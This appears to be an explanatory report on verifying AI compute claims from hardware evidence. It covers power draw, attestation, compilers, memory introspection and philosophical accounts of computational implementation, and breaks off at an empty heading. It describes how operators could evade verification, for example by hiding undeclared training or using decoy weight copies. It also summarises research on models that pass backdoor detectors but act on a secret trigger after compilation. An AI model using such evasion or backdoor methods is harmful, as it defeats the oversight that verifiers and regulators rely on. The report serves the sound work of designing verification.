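# Verifying AI computations from hardware: what physical evidence can and cannot confirm

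## What it means to verify a computation from hardware

Verifying an AI computation from hardware means checking a claim about what a computer did against physical evidence, such as how much power the machine drew, which chips it contains, what those chips recorded about their own activity, and whether the same work gives the same results elsewhere. The operator, who runs the hardware, makes the claim, and the verifier checks it without having to trust the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls these roles "Prover" and "Verifier", terms taken from computer security. The field is young. Baker, Kulp and colleagues found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 explicitly on verifying frontier AI, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices those papers propose.

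For the purposes of this report, an AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them with input data. Training produces the weights. The developer usually starts with random numbers, runs a dataset through the procedure and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Inference uses the finished model to answer a user's text without changing the weights. Almost all the computation in both training and inference is the same kind of arithmetic, done on the same kind of chip.

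Cloud customers, regulators and governments all have reasons to want such checks. A customer who rents a model over the internet sees only the answers, with no guarantee that the intended model produced them, as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out. The provider may serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, or the same model with its weights rounded more coarsely ("quantised"). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists quantisation among the deviations that are hard to detect from outside. Regulators have the same problem at a larger scale. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means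 of checking the figures that developers report. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but identifying the users does not show what the chips computed. The problem is hardest for states that consider agreements with each other. That same month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals could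 become "concrete, checkable claims".

### Why the verifier cannot simply read the software

Inspecting the software is not enough to verify a computation, because the operator controls the machine and can show an inspector one program while running another. The machine's own records have the same problem. As Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) observe in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, utilisation counters, on-chip clocks and records of memory traffic all come from silicon that the operator controls.

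The other obstacle is secrecy. Weights and training data are among an AI company's most valuable property, and the prompts that a deployed model receives belong to its users. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring training runs, therefore set two requirements that are in tension. The checks must not carry a high risk of leaking weights, data or hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for a training run), and they must hold up against cheating by government hacking groups. Between states, even the location of a data centre or its total capacity can be sensitive, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses as the "transparency-security tradeoff". Shavit also assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", who may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.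 This assumption is useful because a check can then deter the operator by making cheating likely to be detected, even if cheating remains possible.

The verifier would like to confirm that a statement about secret data is true without seeing the data. An article in Lawfare describes the general approach, in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other only the result, in a form the other can check. Most such designs rely on two standard cryptographic tools.

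A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing one bit of the file gives a very different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same digest. An operator can therefore hand over the digest of its model's weights while keeping the weights secret. If the operator later substitutes another file, that file's digest won't match the one it handed over.

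A digital signature lets people check where a message came from. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a related number, the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a string from the message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the string came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered the message since. A valid signature does not show that the message is true. The core of attestation is that a chip signs a statement about the software loaded on it, using a private key that the chip's owner cannot extract.

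### A server with eight chips

Suppose an operator declares that a server with eight A100 chips, an older Nvidia data-centre processor, served an approved language model for 24 hours at 40% of the server's fp16 capacity and did no training. People who design verification systems aim to check claims like this. For example, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists distinguishing inference from training and confirming that only approved models run as design goals.

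A number format such as fp16 is a rule for storing a number in bits. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. In fp16, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the digits, which gives about three significant decimal figures. Another 16-bit format, bf16, uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the digits. The bit pattern 0011110000000000 is therefore the number 1 in fp16 and 1/128 in bf16. A coarser format, int8, has eight bits and can represent only 256 whole numbers.

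A chip's speed depends on the format. The data sheet from NVIDIA (2021) gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion fp16 operations a second, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the server's capacity for the day is

8 × 312 × 10¹² × 86,400 ≈ 2.16 × 10²⁰ operations,

and the declared 40% comes to about 8.6 × 10¹⁹.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. For each token, it uses every weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token and need fewer operations.) A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, so the declared work would cover about 600 million tokens of prompts and answers. This is tiny by regulatory standards. At full speed, the server would take about 127 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵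 operations, although 10,000 such chips would reach it in 37 days.

The two sides have to define the percentage precisely before anyone can check it. NVIDIA's data sheet also lists 624 trillion fp16 operations a second, but only for "sparse" models, in which the developer has set some of the weights to zero. The 312 trillion figure applies to the chip's tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. On its ordinary cores, the peak is 78 trillion, according to NVIDIA's description of the architecture. The two sides also have to agree on which operations to count. Kimpson and colleagues count every operation the silicon executes, including those the algorithm doesn't strictly require, because each one uses energy. The 40% is an average over the day, so the declaration would be true whether the server ran at full capacity for 9.6 hours and then sat idle or ran at a steady 40%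 all day.

### Five levels at which a claim can be made

We can separate claims about this server into five levels, from the electricity in its wires to the meaning of its answers.

| Level | Sample claim about the server |
|---|---|
| Physical state | Between noon and one o'clock the eight chips drew 2,000 watts on average. |
| Machine instructions | Over the day the tensor cores carried out 8.6 × 10¹⁹ fp16 multiplications and additions. |
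| Program | The server ran a particular inference program with a particular weights file, and ran no training program. |
| Mathematical function | For every prompt, the scores for each possible next token were those that the approved model's formula yields, up to rounding. |
| What the model is doing or representing | The model answered customers' questions about tax and did not help anyone break into a network. |

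The operator's declaration mixes these levels. "Eight A100 chips" is about physical objects, "40% of its fp16 capacity" is about instructions, and "served" and "trained nothing" are about programs. "An approved language model" is about a level above programs, since whoever approved the model presumably cared about how it behaves, not which file it is stored in.

Evidence at one level is often not enough to settle a claim at the next. For example, a chip's power draw does not establish which instructions it ran. Kimpson and colleagues write power draw as *P* = *rF* + *P*₀, where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is everything else, such as idle draw and cooling. The operator can change *r* through the number format, the values multiplied and the supply voltage. A meter on the power feed measures only *P*, so it cannot distinguish a few high-energy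 operations from many low-energy ones that draw the same total power.

Two quite different programs can compute the same function, so a verifier who accepts only one exact program may reject honest work. A quantised copy of a model, however, computes a slightly different function from the original, and a user might not notice the difference from the answers.

Hardware evidence helps least with the rows at the top of the table. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a chip's overall activity is likely to look very similar whether a model is answering questions about sports or about cybersecurity. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Full access to the weights would not settle the matter either, because, according to the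 UN Scientific Advisory Board, current techniques for understanding the inner workings of AI systems are inadequate for verifying those systems to other parties.

Proposals for verifiable chips differ in how high-level the claims they try to verify are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes certifying the amount of computation, certifying the type of workload (AI or not, training or deployment), and verifying details of the model or dataset. The amount of computation is a fact about instructions and the type of workload is a fact about programs, but one of the paper's examples of a detail, whether a dataset contains high-risk content, depends on what the data mean. Any scheme that starts from low-level records needs a way to connect them to high-level claims. For *receipts* that chips would issue about their work, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled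 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) requires an automatic procedure, running on the device, that maps their contents to the high-level claim the verifier cares about. Without this procedure, someone would have to inspect the details, which would expose the operator's secrets.

### Four parts of one claim

The operator's sentence about its server contains four assertions, and no single piece of evidence covers them all.

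One claim to verify is that the work ran on a particular machine. An operator could show the verifier a compliant server while another did the work, or present eight weaker chips as A100s. The verifier therefore needs a way to tie the evidence to particular chips, such as a signature from a key inside each chip or a physical inspection.

To check a claim that a machine ran particular software, the verifier keeps a list of digests for approved programs and weights, and compares them with the digests of what the server loaded. The digest of a file on disk is not enough, because an operator can possess an approved model without using it. Someone or something trustworthy has to compute the digest from what is in the chip's memory.

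One claim to verify is that the declared work took place. Even with the right model in memory, the server might have answered half as many prompts as the operator reports, or answered some of them with another model. The verifier can ask for a sample of prompts and answers and rerun the work on hardware it trusts. Anchuri and colleagues propose a check for inference that needs less computation. The provider uses hashes to commit in advance to a record of the model's intermediate values, then reveals only a few entries along randomly chosen paths. Power readings cannot replace these checks because a power meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran. Kimpson and colleagues have to assume that it ran in order to begin their analysis.

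The claim that nothing else ran is the hardest of the four to verify, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the field's challenges. A genuine answer from the approved model is evidence that the model ran, but no number of genuine answers shows that the server did not also train something between them. Shavit's approach is indirect. The operator shows that no forbidden training run took place partly by proving which other runs did. For the eight chips, the operator would likewise have to account for the 60% of capacity declared unused. If that was 14.4 hours of free machine time, it leaves room for 1.3 × 10²⁰ fp16 operations. In int8, which the A100 processes at up to 624 trillion operations a second, it leaves room for 2.6 × 10²⁰, more than the server's entire fp16 capacity for the day.

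Baker and colleagues similarly separate checking that declared uses are accurate from checking that declared clusters have no undeclared uses. They warn that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will go where detection is least likely. Their scheme also includes two questions that the operator's sentence leaves out. The first is whether the declared model has the properties the rules require, which the people who approved it must answer. The second is whether the operator has more machines elsewhere, since even perfect evidence about this server would not prevent the operator from training any model it liked on another one.

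## How layers of abstraction separate voltages from software

Engineers build computers in abstraction layers, levels of description that each leave out the detail of the level below. A programmer can multiply two matrices without knowing which transistors will switch, and transistor designers don't need to know what a matrix is. This makes computers practical to build, but it is a problem for a verifier because the evidence comes mostly from the lower layers, while the claim is about the upper ones. We can see how the layers connect by following a single operation down through the server with eight A100 chips.

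The operation is one multiply-add, in which the chip multiplies one of the language model's weights by an input value and adds the product to a running total. Suppose the weight is 3.140625.

### From the model to the chip's instructions

Developers usually write a model in Python with a library such as PyTorch. At this level, each weight belongs to a named layer, and the code defines the sizes of each layer's matrices and the path data take through the layers. The code does not specify which chip will do the arithmetic or the order in which it will do the multiplications.

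A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, fills in those details. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes three stages in PyTorch's compiler. The first records the model's operations as a graph, the second turns the graph into lower-level code, and the third produces kernels, the small programs that run on the chip. A kernel contains details that the graph lacked, such as how to cut a large matrix into blocks that fit the chip's fast memory, but it no longer contains the names of the layers. The boundaries between operations often disappear too, because the compiler merges neighbouring operations to save time. In a toy example from *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the original model computes (0.1*x* + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0, and the compiled version computes 0.1*x* + 0.2. Someone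 who saw only the compiled version could not work out the original, because infinitely many formulas simplify to the same thing.

One layer can compile to many different kernels. *PyGraph* (2025) explains that PyTorch may generate a new kernel or call a ready-made one from a library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS. According to *Trident* (2026), the compiler also makes a new specialised version when a call does not fit any stored version. A change in input shape can be enough to trigger this. The choice between fp16, bf16 and int8 further multiplies the number of possible kernels.

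A matrix-multiplication kernel receives the weights as input, so the same kernel can work for any model with matrices of a suitable size, in both training and inference. The work also need not be AI. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, mention that tensor cores are used to reconstruct medical images and run engineering simulations.

*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's tools translate a kernel into instructions in two steps. They first translate it into PTX, an instruction set that does not depend on the chip, and then into SASS, the chip's own instruction set, which changes between generations. NVIDIA publishes a specification for PTX but not for SASS, so researchers have had to reverse-engineer SASS. The same PTX instruction can also run on different circuits, depending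 on the chip. For example, one instruction for multiplying small matrices uses the tensor cores on NVIDIA's Volta chips, but on the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, it becomes a series of multiply-adds on the slower ordinary cores. The operator's 40% refers to tensor-core capacity, so the same PTX program could count towards that figure on one chip and not on another.

In SASS, our multiply-add no longer appears separately. According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), the basic tensor-core operation on Ampere chips multiplies a 16 × 16 block of numbers by a 16 × 8 block, so one instruction performs 2,048 multiply-adds. The operator's declared day of work comes to about 2 × 10¹⁶ such instructions, spread over the 432 tensor cores that *FHECore* (2026) counts in each A100. An instruction identifies its inputs by the registers that hold them, which are small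 stores close to the arithmetic circuits. It does not indicate which layer or model the numbers came from.

### From bits to voltages

In its register, the weight is the bit pattern 0100001001001000. The same 16 bits have other values under other rules.

| Rule for interpreting the bits | Value |
|---|---|
| Whole number | 16,968 |
| fp16 | 3.140625 |
| bf16 | 50 |
| Two letters of text (ASCII) | BH |

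The bits don't indicate whether they should be read as fp16 or bf16. The instruction determines the format by sending them to a circuit for one or the other. A verifier with a copy of the register would therefore need the instruction to learn that the value is 3.140625, and the surrounding program to learn that it is a weight rather than part of an intermediate result.

The tensor core then does the arithmetic, which permanently discards some information. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the A100 adds fp16 products in groups of eight, together with the running total. The circuit lines up all nine numbers with the largest and cuts off any digits that fall too far to the right. If one product is 1, the other seven are 2⁻²⁵ each and the running total is zero, their model of the circuit gives exactly 1, although the seven small products together are big enough to change the last digit of the result.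 Only the total remains after the addition, and many other sets of products would have given the same total. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't specify the order of addition or the rounding, as Valpey and colleagues note, and this is one reason honest runs of the same model can differ slightly.

The multipliers and adders consist of logic gates. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. A handful of gates can add two bits and produce a carry, and a row of these circuits can add longer numbers. Each gate consists of a few transistors, which act as switches. At this point we need an encoding, the rule that says which physical states count as which symbols. Typically, any voltage above one threshold counts as 1 and any voltage below a lower threshold counts as 0. (Philosophers disagree about whether the physics alone could fix this rule.)

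A transistor-level description includes exact voltages, timing and heat, which a gate-level description leaves out. But a transistor works the same way in a circuit that multiplies weights as in one that moves data, so we can tell which kind of circuit it belongs to only if we know how it connects to the rest of the chip.

Working back from a lower layer to a higher one is possible to some extent. Researchers have written decompilers, including DnD (2022) and NeuroScope (2025), that try to recover a neural network from its compiled program. Others have developed defences against them. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026), which cites both decompilers and several earlier defences, is about disguising the arithmetic in a compiled network. A company may want this disguise to protect its model from theft, but it would obstruct a verifier just as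 much.

### Rebuilding software from raw memory

Computer security researchers have worked on a version of this problem for more than twenty years. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, and the program beneath it that runs it is called the hypervisor. According to *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed virtual machine introspection in 2003, a method that examines a virtual machine's memory and registers from outside. An intruder who has taken over the operating system inside the virtual machine still cannot switch off the monitor.

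The disadvantage is that the monitor reads bytes, while people want to know about programs, files and network connections. *Unveiling Dynamic Binary Instrumentation Techniques* (2025) defines this "semantic gap" as a disparity in abstractions. To list the programs running in a virtual machine, the monitor needs the memory address of the operating system's first process record, and the positions within each record of the program's name and the next record's address. It can then follow the addresses from record to record. The layout of these records differs between operating systems and often between versions of the same one, and with the wrong layout the monitor produces nonsense.

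People have traditionally written the rules for interpreting memory by hand. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) proposes training classifiers to recognise structures in memory automatically. This saves labour, but the classifiers still need labelled examples. An intruder can also change the operating system so that previously correct knowledge of its memory structures no longer applies. For example, if malware removes its own record from a chain of records, a monitor that follows the chain will miss it.

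The gap would be just as wide for a monitor that copied the memory of our server's eight chips. In fp16, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 gigabytes per chip if the operator divides it evenly. A copy of one chip's memory would contain an eighth of the model as unlabelled 16-bit patterns, mixed with intermediate results and data from users' prompts. The verifier would have to find the weights and put them in the right order before it could compute a digest and compare it with the approved model's. The operator could supply a map of the memory, but a dishonest operator's map could point to an intact copy of the approved model while the chips use different weights stored elsewhere.

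RealmEye, a system built by Qu and colleagues, deals with a similar danger. It inspects confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware shields even from the hypervisor, and it runs in a small piece of trusted firmware below them. It starts from an address in a processor register and locates the operating system's other structures from there, rather than using a map supplied from outside, which might have been tampered with. It can also keep the times of its scans secret, because a hypervisor with advance notice could alert the malware to restore everything to normal. In tests on a simulated Arm processor, RealmEye detected a known piece of malware that hides processes and redirects calls to the operating system. It still depends on the processor and firmware being trustworthy, and it relies on prior knowledge of the operating system's structures.

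### Source code and compiled code

An operator might offer to let inspectors read its source code, the version of a program that people write. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained why reading the source does not show what the machine runs. The machine runs a binary, the instructions that a compiler produces from the source, and the compiler may add instructions that are not in the source.

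Thompson's example was the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to compile each new version. He first changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it inserted code to accept an extra password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both changes into the new version. After compiling this once, he could delete both changes from the source. From then on, a compiler built from the clean source would still contain them, because the existing compiler binary inserted them during compilation.

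The same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, and in processor microcode. Thompson warned that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels. The notes to an online edition of his lecture mention a PhD dissertation that describes a countermeasure. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary is a faithful product of its source, the final output should match it bit for bit. The method needs a second compiler without the same trick, and a compiling process that always gives the same output for the same input.

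The verifier therefore needs a digest of the binary on the operator's server, and assurance that a trustworthy compiler produced it. Even these may not cover everything, because PyTorch can produce kernels while the model is running. According to Valpey and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver also translates PTX into SASS at that stage if the program does not include SASS for the chip. An inspector who took digests of all the files on the server in the morning might therefore have no digest of the instructions it ran in the afternoon. The inspector could also take digests of the compiler and the driver, or the two sides could agree that the operator will compile everything in advance.

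Compilers can also change a neural network's behaviour when nobody has tampered with them. Computers round their results, so when a compiler rearranges a sum to make it faster, the answer can change slightly. Chen and colleagues call a compiled model strictly equivalent to the original if it gives the same scores for every input, and decision equivalent if it gives the same final answer for every input. They compiled three image classifiers with three widely used compilers, ran each on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip, and compared the results on 100 random test images. In every case some scores differed, by less than about a millionth, but the final answers were all the same.

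Even a tiny difference introduced by compilation can change a model's answer when its two highest scores are almost equal. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and for 31 of them found input patterns that changed the model's answer after compilation. They also built models to exploit this effect. These models behaved normally before compilation and passed four detectors for hidden behaviour, but after an official, unmodified compiler compiled them, a secret pattern in the input controlled their answers. An inspector could therefore approve a file of weights, check that the compiler was genuine, and still end up with a model that behaves differently from the one tested.

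More testing helps, up to a point. *ProCerDCL* (2026) notes that a compiled model may agree with the original on one test input and disagree on another that is almost indistinguishable from it. It instead proposes sampling inputs to estimate the probability of disagreement. Each sample requires running both versions, and showing that disagreements are very rare takes many samples. The process must be repeated for each new compiler or revision of the model. An agreement between an operator and a verifier would therefore have to specify whether "the approved model" means a file of weights, or those weights compiled in a particular way.

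### A chip with every voltage visible

Much of the trouble so far has come from missing information, which complete physical data might fix. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) had almost complete data on a microprocessor, a system that people already understand. They used it to test whether the usual methods of neuroscience could explain a brain if the data were good enough.

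The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors from the images. They used the wiring to write a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. The simulator outputs the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

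They began with the equivalent of brain damage, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong would be part of something general, such as an adder, that happened to matter for that game's start-up, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

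Recordings of activity were similarly misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the five examples Jonas and Kording present had no direct role in setting it. Regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of how parts influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

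None of the analyses revealed how the chip computes, something undergraduates in electrical engineering learn. The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from the registers through the arithmetic circuits and stores the result.

This failure has limits as evidence. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they recorded only the start-up of three games and that the experiments would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. The failure also does not mean that the information was missing from the data, because the simulator runs the games using only the wiring and the behaviour of transistors.

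An engineer with the chip's design documents could interpret the same data easily. The documents show which wires belong to each register and which bit pattern stands for each instruction, so the engineer could convert the voltages into bits and the bits into a list of the instructions the chip carried out. Jonas and Kording similarly write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. They did use such knowledge to identify the clock among their six components, by comparing the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

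A verifier is in a better position than a neuroscientist, because people designed the chip and the operator has declared what it ran. The verifier can work out what the declared program should look like on that chip and check whether the evidence fits, without having to discover how an unknown machine works. This requires reference designs, including the circuit layout, the instruction set, the compiled program and its memory layout. The verifier must get these from someone other than the operator or be able to check them independently.

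For an A100, outsiders have only part of this. Khattak and Mikaitis reconstructed the arithmetic of the tensor cores by feeding them test inputs and refining a software model until the two agreed on as many as ten million random cases, a tiny share of the about 10⁷⁷ possible for one type of instruction. They discovered one oddity, in how the chip handles extremely small numbers, only after a user reported that the model and the hardware disagreed. The manufacturer's documentation is not always reliable either. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) found that code for multiplying 4-bit numbers on a newer NVIDIA chip contained a different machine instruction from the one NVIDIA documented. A verifier would therefore want the full designs from the manufacturer and some way to confirm that the chips in the server match them.

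Reference designs help most with work the operator has declared, because the verifier knows what to look for. If the server also ran an undeclared program, the verifier could still use the chip's documents to decode the program's instructions, but would have no reference for what the program was meant to do.

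## Whether a physical state fixes which computation is done

Chip designers could have let a low voltage stand for 1 and a high voltage for 0, and the transistors would behave exactly as before. This raises the question of whether a machine's physics determines what it computes, or whether the answer depends partly on someone's choice of encoding. If it depended entirely on that choice, a verifier could record every voltage in a server and there would still be no fact about what the server computed.

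Philosophers call this the problem of computational implementation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* surveys the attempts to solve it. A computation here is something abstract, such as a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next, and the problem is to say when a physical object follows those rules. Many of the philosophers came to the problem from the study of the mind, but their arguments apply equally to servers. They took it up because the theory that thinking is a computation in the brain would be uninformative if every object carried out the same computation.

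### A rock that computes

The simplest answer, now called the "simple mapping account", comes from Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that, whenever the rules lead from state *s*₁ to state *s*₂, a system in a physical state paired with *s*₁ goes on to one paired with *s*₂. Several physical states may be paired with the same computational state, just as any voltage above a threshold counts as 1.

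This idea seems less reasonable when we apply it to a rock. The encyclopedia's example pairs a rock warming in the morning sun with a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so with feedback it alternates forever. We can match the rock's temperatures to the gate's states like this.

| Step | Temperature of the rock | State of the gate |
|---|---|---|
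| 1 | *T* | 0 |
| 2 | *T* + 1 | 1 |
| 3 | *T* + 2 | 0 |
| 4 | *T* + 3 | 1 |

Whenever the rock is at a "0" temperature, it goes next to a "1" temperature, and vice versa, so by the simple mapping account it implements the gate. If we instead paired *T* with 0 and the other three temperatures with 1, the same rock on the same morning would implement a switch that turns on and stays on.

### The arguments of Putnam and Searle

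In an appendix to a 1988 book, Putnam turned this trick into a general proof, meant to show that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. By then he had given up the view that the mind is a computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes Putnam's construction and criticizes it in detail.

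Putnam's example follows a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. He assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity from outside act on it like a clock. He divides the seven minutes into seven intervals and groups the physical states that occur in each, which gives seven states, *s*₁ to *s*₇. He picks an automaton that alternates between A and B. He defines a physical state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and a state *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", and pairs *a* with A and *b* with B. The rock then goes through *abababa* while the automaton goes through ABABABA. The method works for any automaton without inputs, since we can always list the automaton's states in order and pair them with the rock's states over the same period.

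John Searle argued less formally for a similar conclusion in 1992. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, describes Searle's example of a brick wall behind a computer running Microsoft Word. The wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, and Searle thought some pattern in their motion almost certainly matched the pattern of electrical activity in the computer. If so, the wall is running Word too. Searle did not identify the matching pattern, and Sprevak grants that a sceptic could reasonably ask him to. Putnam's recipe is harder to dismiss because it constructs such a pattern.

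Chalmers accepts the assumption that the rock never repeats a state, and adds that the result would still be striking if it held only for systems that never repeat. Many people object instead to grouping states that have nothing in common except their place in the schedule, such as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇". But ordinary computers also group very different physical states together. Sprevak points out that many computers represent the same state by different signals in different components. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings. Peter Godfrey-Smith has tried, by requiring that the physical states that represent one symbol be physically similar.

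The proof is weaker where it claims that one state causes the next. Putnam argued that a being who knew all the laws of nature could deduce the rock's state in the next minute from its present state and everything that acts on it during that minute. Chalmers replies that the premises cannot legitimately include those later influences, because the deduction is trivial if we already know what will happen to the rock. If the weather had been slightly different, the rock might have gone into a state outside the sequence, and Putnam's construction does not rule this out.

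Jack Copeland objected to the order of Putnam's steps. Someone who honestly describes an object as a computer first identifies its physical states, then fixes what they stand for, and then lets the object run to find out the answer. Putnam starts from the answer and divides the rock's history into states that match it. To write the mapping that makes a wall run Word, we would need a list of the states Word goes through, and we would have to get that list from a real computer, so the wall contributes nothing to the computation.

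### What a stricter account has to require

Chalmers's own remedy is to require that the rules also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. The simple account requires only that the rock went from *a* to *b* on this occasion. On a counterfactual account, any system in state *a* must go to *b* however it got there, and the same goes for every rule of the automaton, including rules that the actual run never used. The warming rock fails this test because a rock at temperature *T* in the evening would cool down instead of going to *b*. Chalmers says Putnam had captured only "a particular trace" of the automaton, meaning the list of states from one run.

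The same conclusion follows from related accounts, for slightly different reasons. A causal account requires the earlier physical state to cause the later one, but the rock warms up because of the sun, not because it was at *T*. A dispositional account requires the object to have a standing tendency to make the transition, but rocks have no tendency to warm up by themselves.

A counterfactual requirement alone is too weak, as Chalmers showed. Suppose the rock has a clock, which is any part that reliably runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that stays where someone sets it. The automaton in this example has the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C, and the actual run alternates between A and B. We pair the clock's ticks with A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and with C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Under this pairing, the rock would have gone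 from C to D if it had been in C. A wristwatch and a few movable marks could serve as the clock and dial, so nearly any object can meet the requirement.

Requiring inputs and outputs helps more. A word processor has to take in keystrokes and put out text, and a wall does neither. But this requirement constrains only what goes in and out. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives with one that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway, so their inputs and outputs are the same. If we attach a dial and a recorder that keeps a list of all inputs so far, the first machine also meets the counterfactual conditions for running the prime test, because the recorder has a different physical state for every input history and we can pair those states with the steps of the test. Chalmers calls the result "quite counterintuitive" and accepts that there is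 no easy way around it for this type of automaton.

Chalmers therefore modelled computations as combinatorial state automata instead. In this kind of machine, a state is a list of values, each held by a separate part of the system, and rules specify how each part's next value depends on the others. To implement the machine, a physical system has to get these dependencies right for every combination of values. Each part of a fake would have to carry a record of what all the other parts had done, so a system with three parts would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps, it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers concludes that no realistic object implements a complex computation by accident, though he admits that astronomically large fakes remain logically possible and that he would like to rule them out too.

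Sprevak doubts that even this works. Chalmers requires each part to be a distinct region of space, and Sprevak argues that real computers can break this rule. An early form of memory stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, where different pulses passed through the same place at different times. He also argues that the rule is too permissive. Putnam's recipe applies to any region of a rock, and we could treat the borders between regions as their inputs and outputs. Sprevak writes that it would not be hard to make this construction hold for counterfactual cases too, but he does not show how, and Chalmers's calculation about the growth of fakes suggests that the construction would have to be enormous. Sprevak's objection that real computers can break the rule seems stronger. It leaves open what makes two parts of a machine independent, and Sprevak suggests that the answer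 has to mention what the parts represent.

All these accounts still allow that a rock computes something, since most objects satisfy the rules of some very simple automaton. Chalmers accepts this because, although an observer may choose which true description of an object to use, whether a description is true is objective. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account is more restrictive. A computer must be a mechanism, meaning an object whose parts have functions, and one of those functions must be to process signals according to rules that could equally well govern some other material. A rock's parts have no functions, so on this account it computes nothing.

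The mechanistic account also allows for errors. If a faulty chip should have returned *f*(*x*) but returned something else, then on a causal account it computed some other function. On the mechanistic account, it failed to compute *f*, because computing *f* is what the chip is for. Most engineers would agree, but this account depends on a fact about the chip's purpose. For an A100, we can find that in the design documents.

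### The robust mapping account

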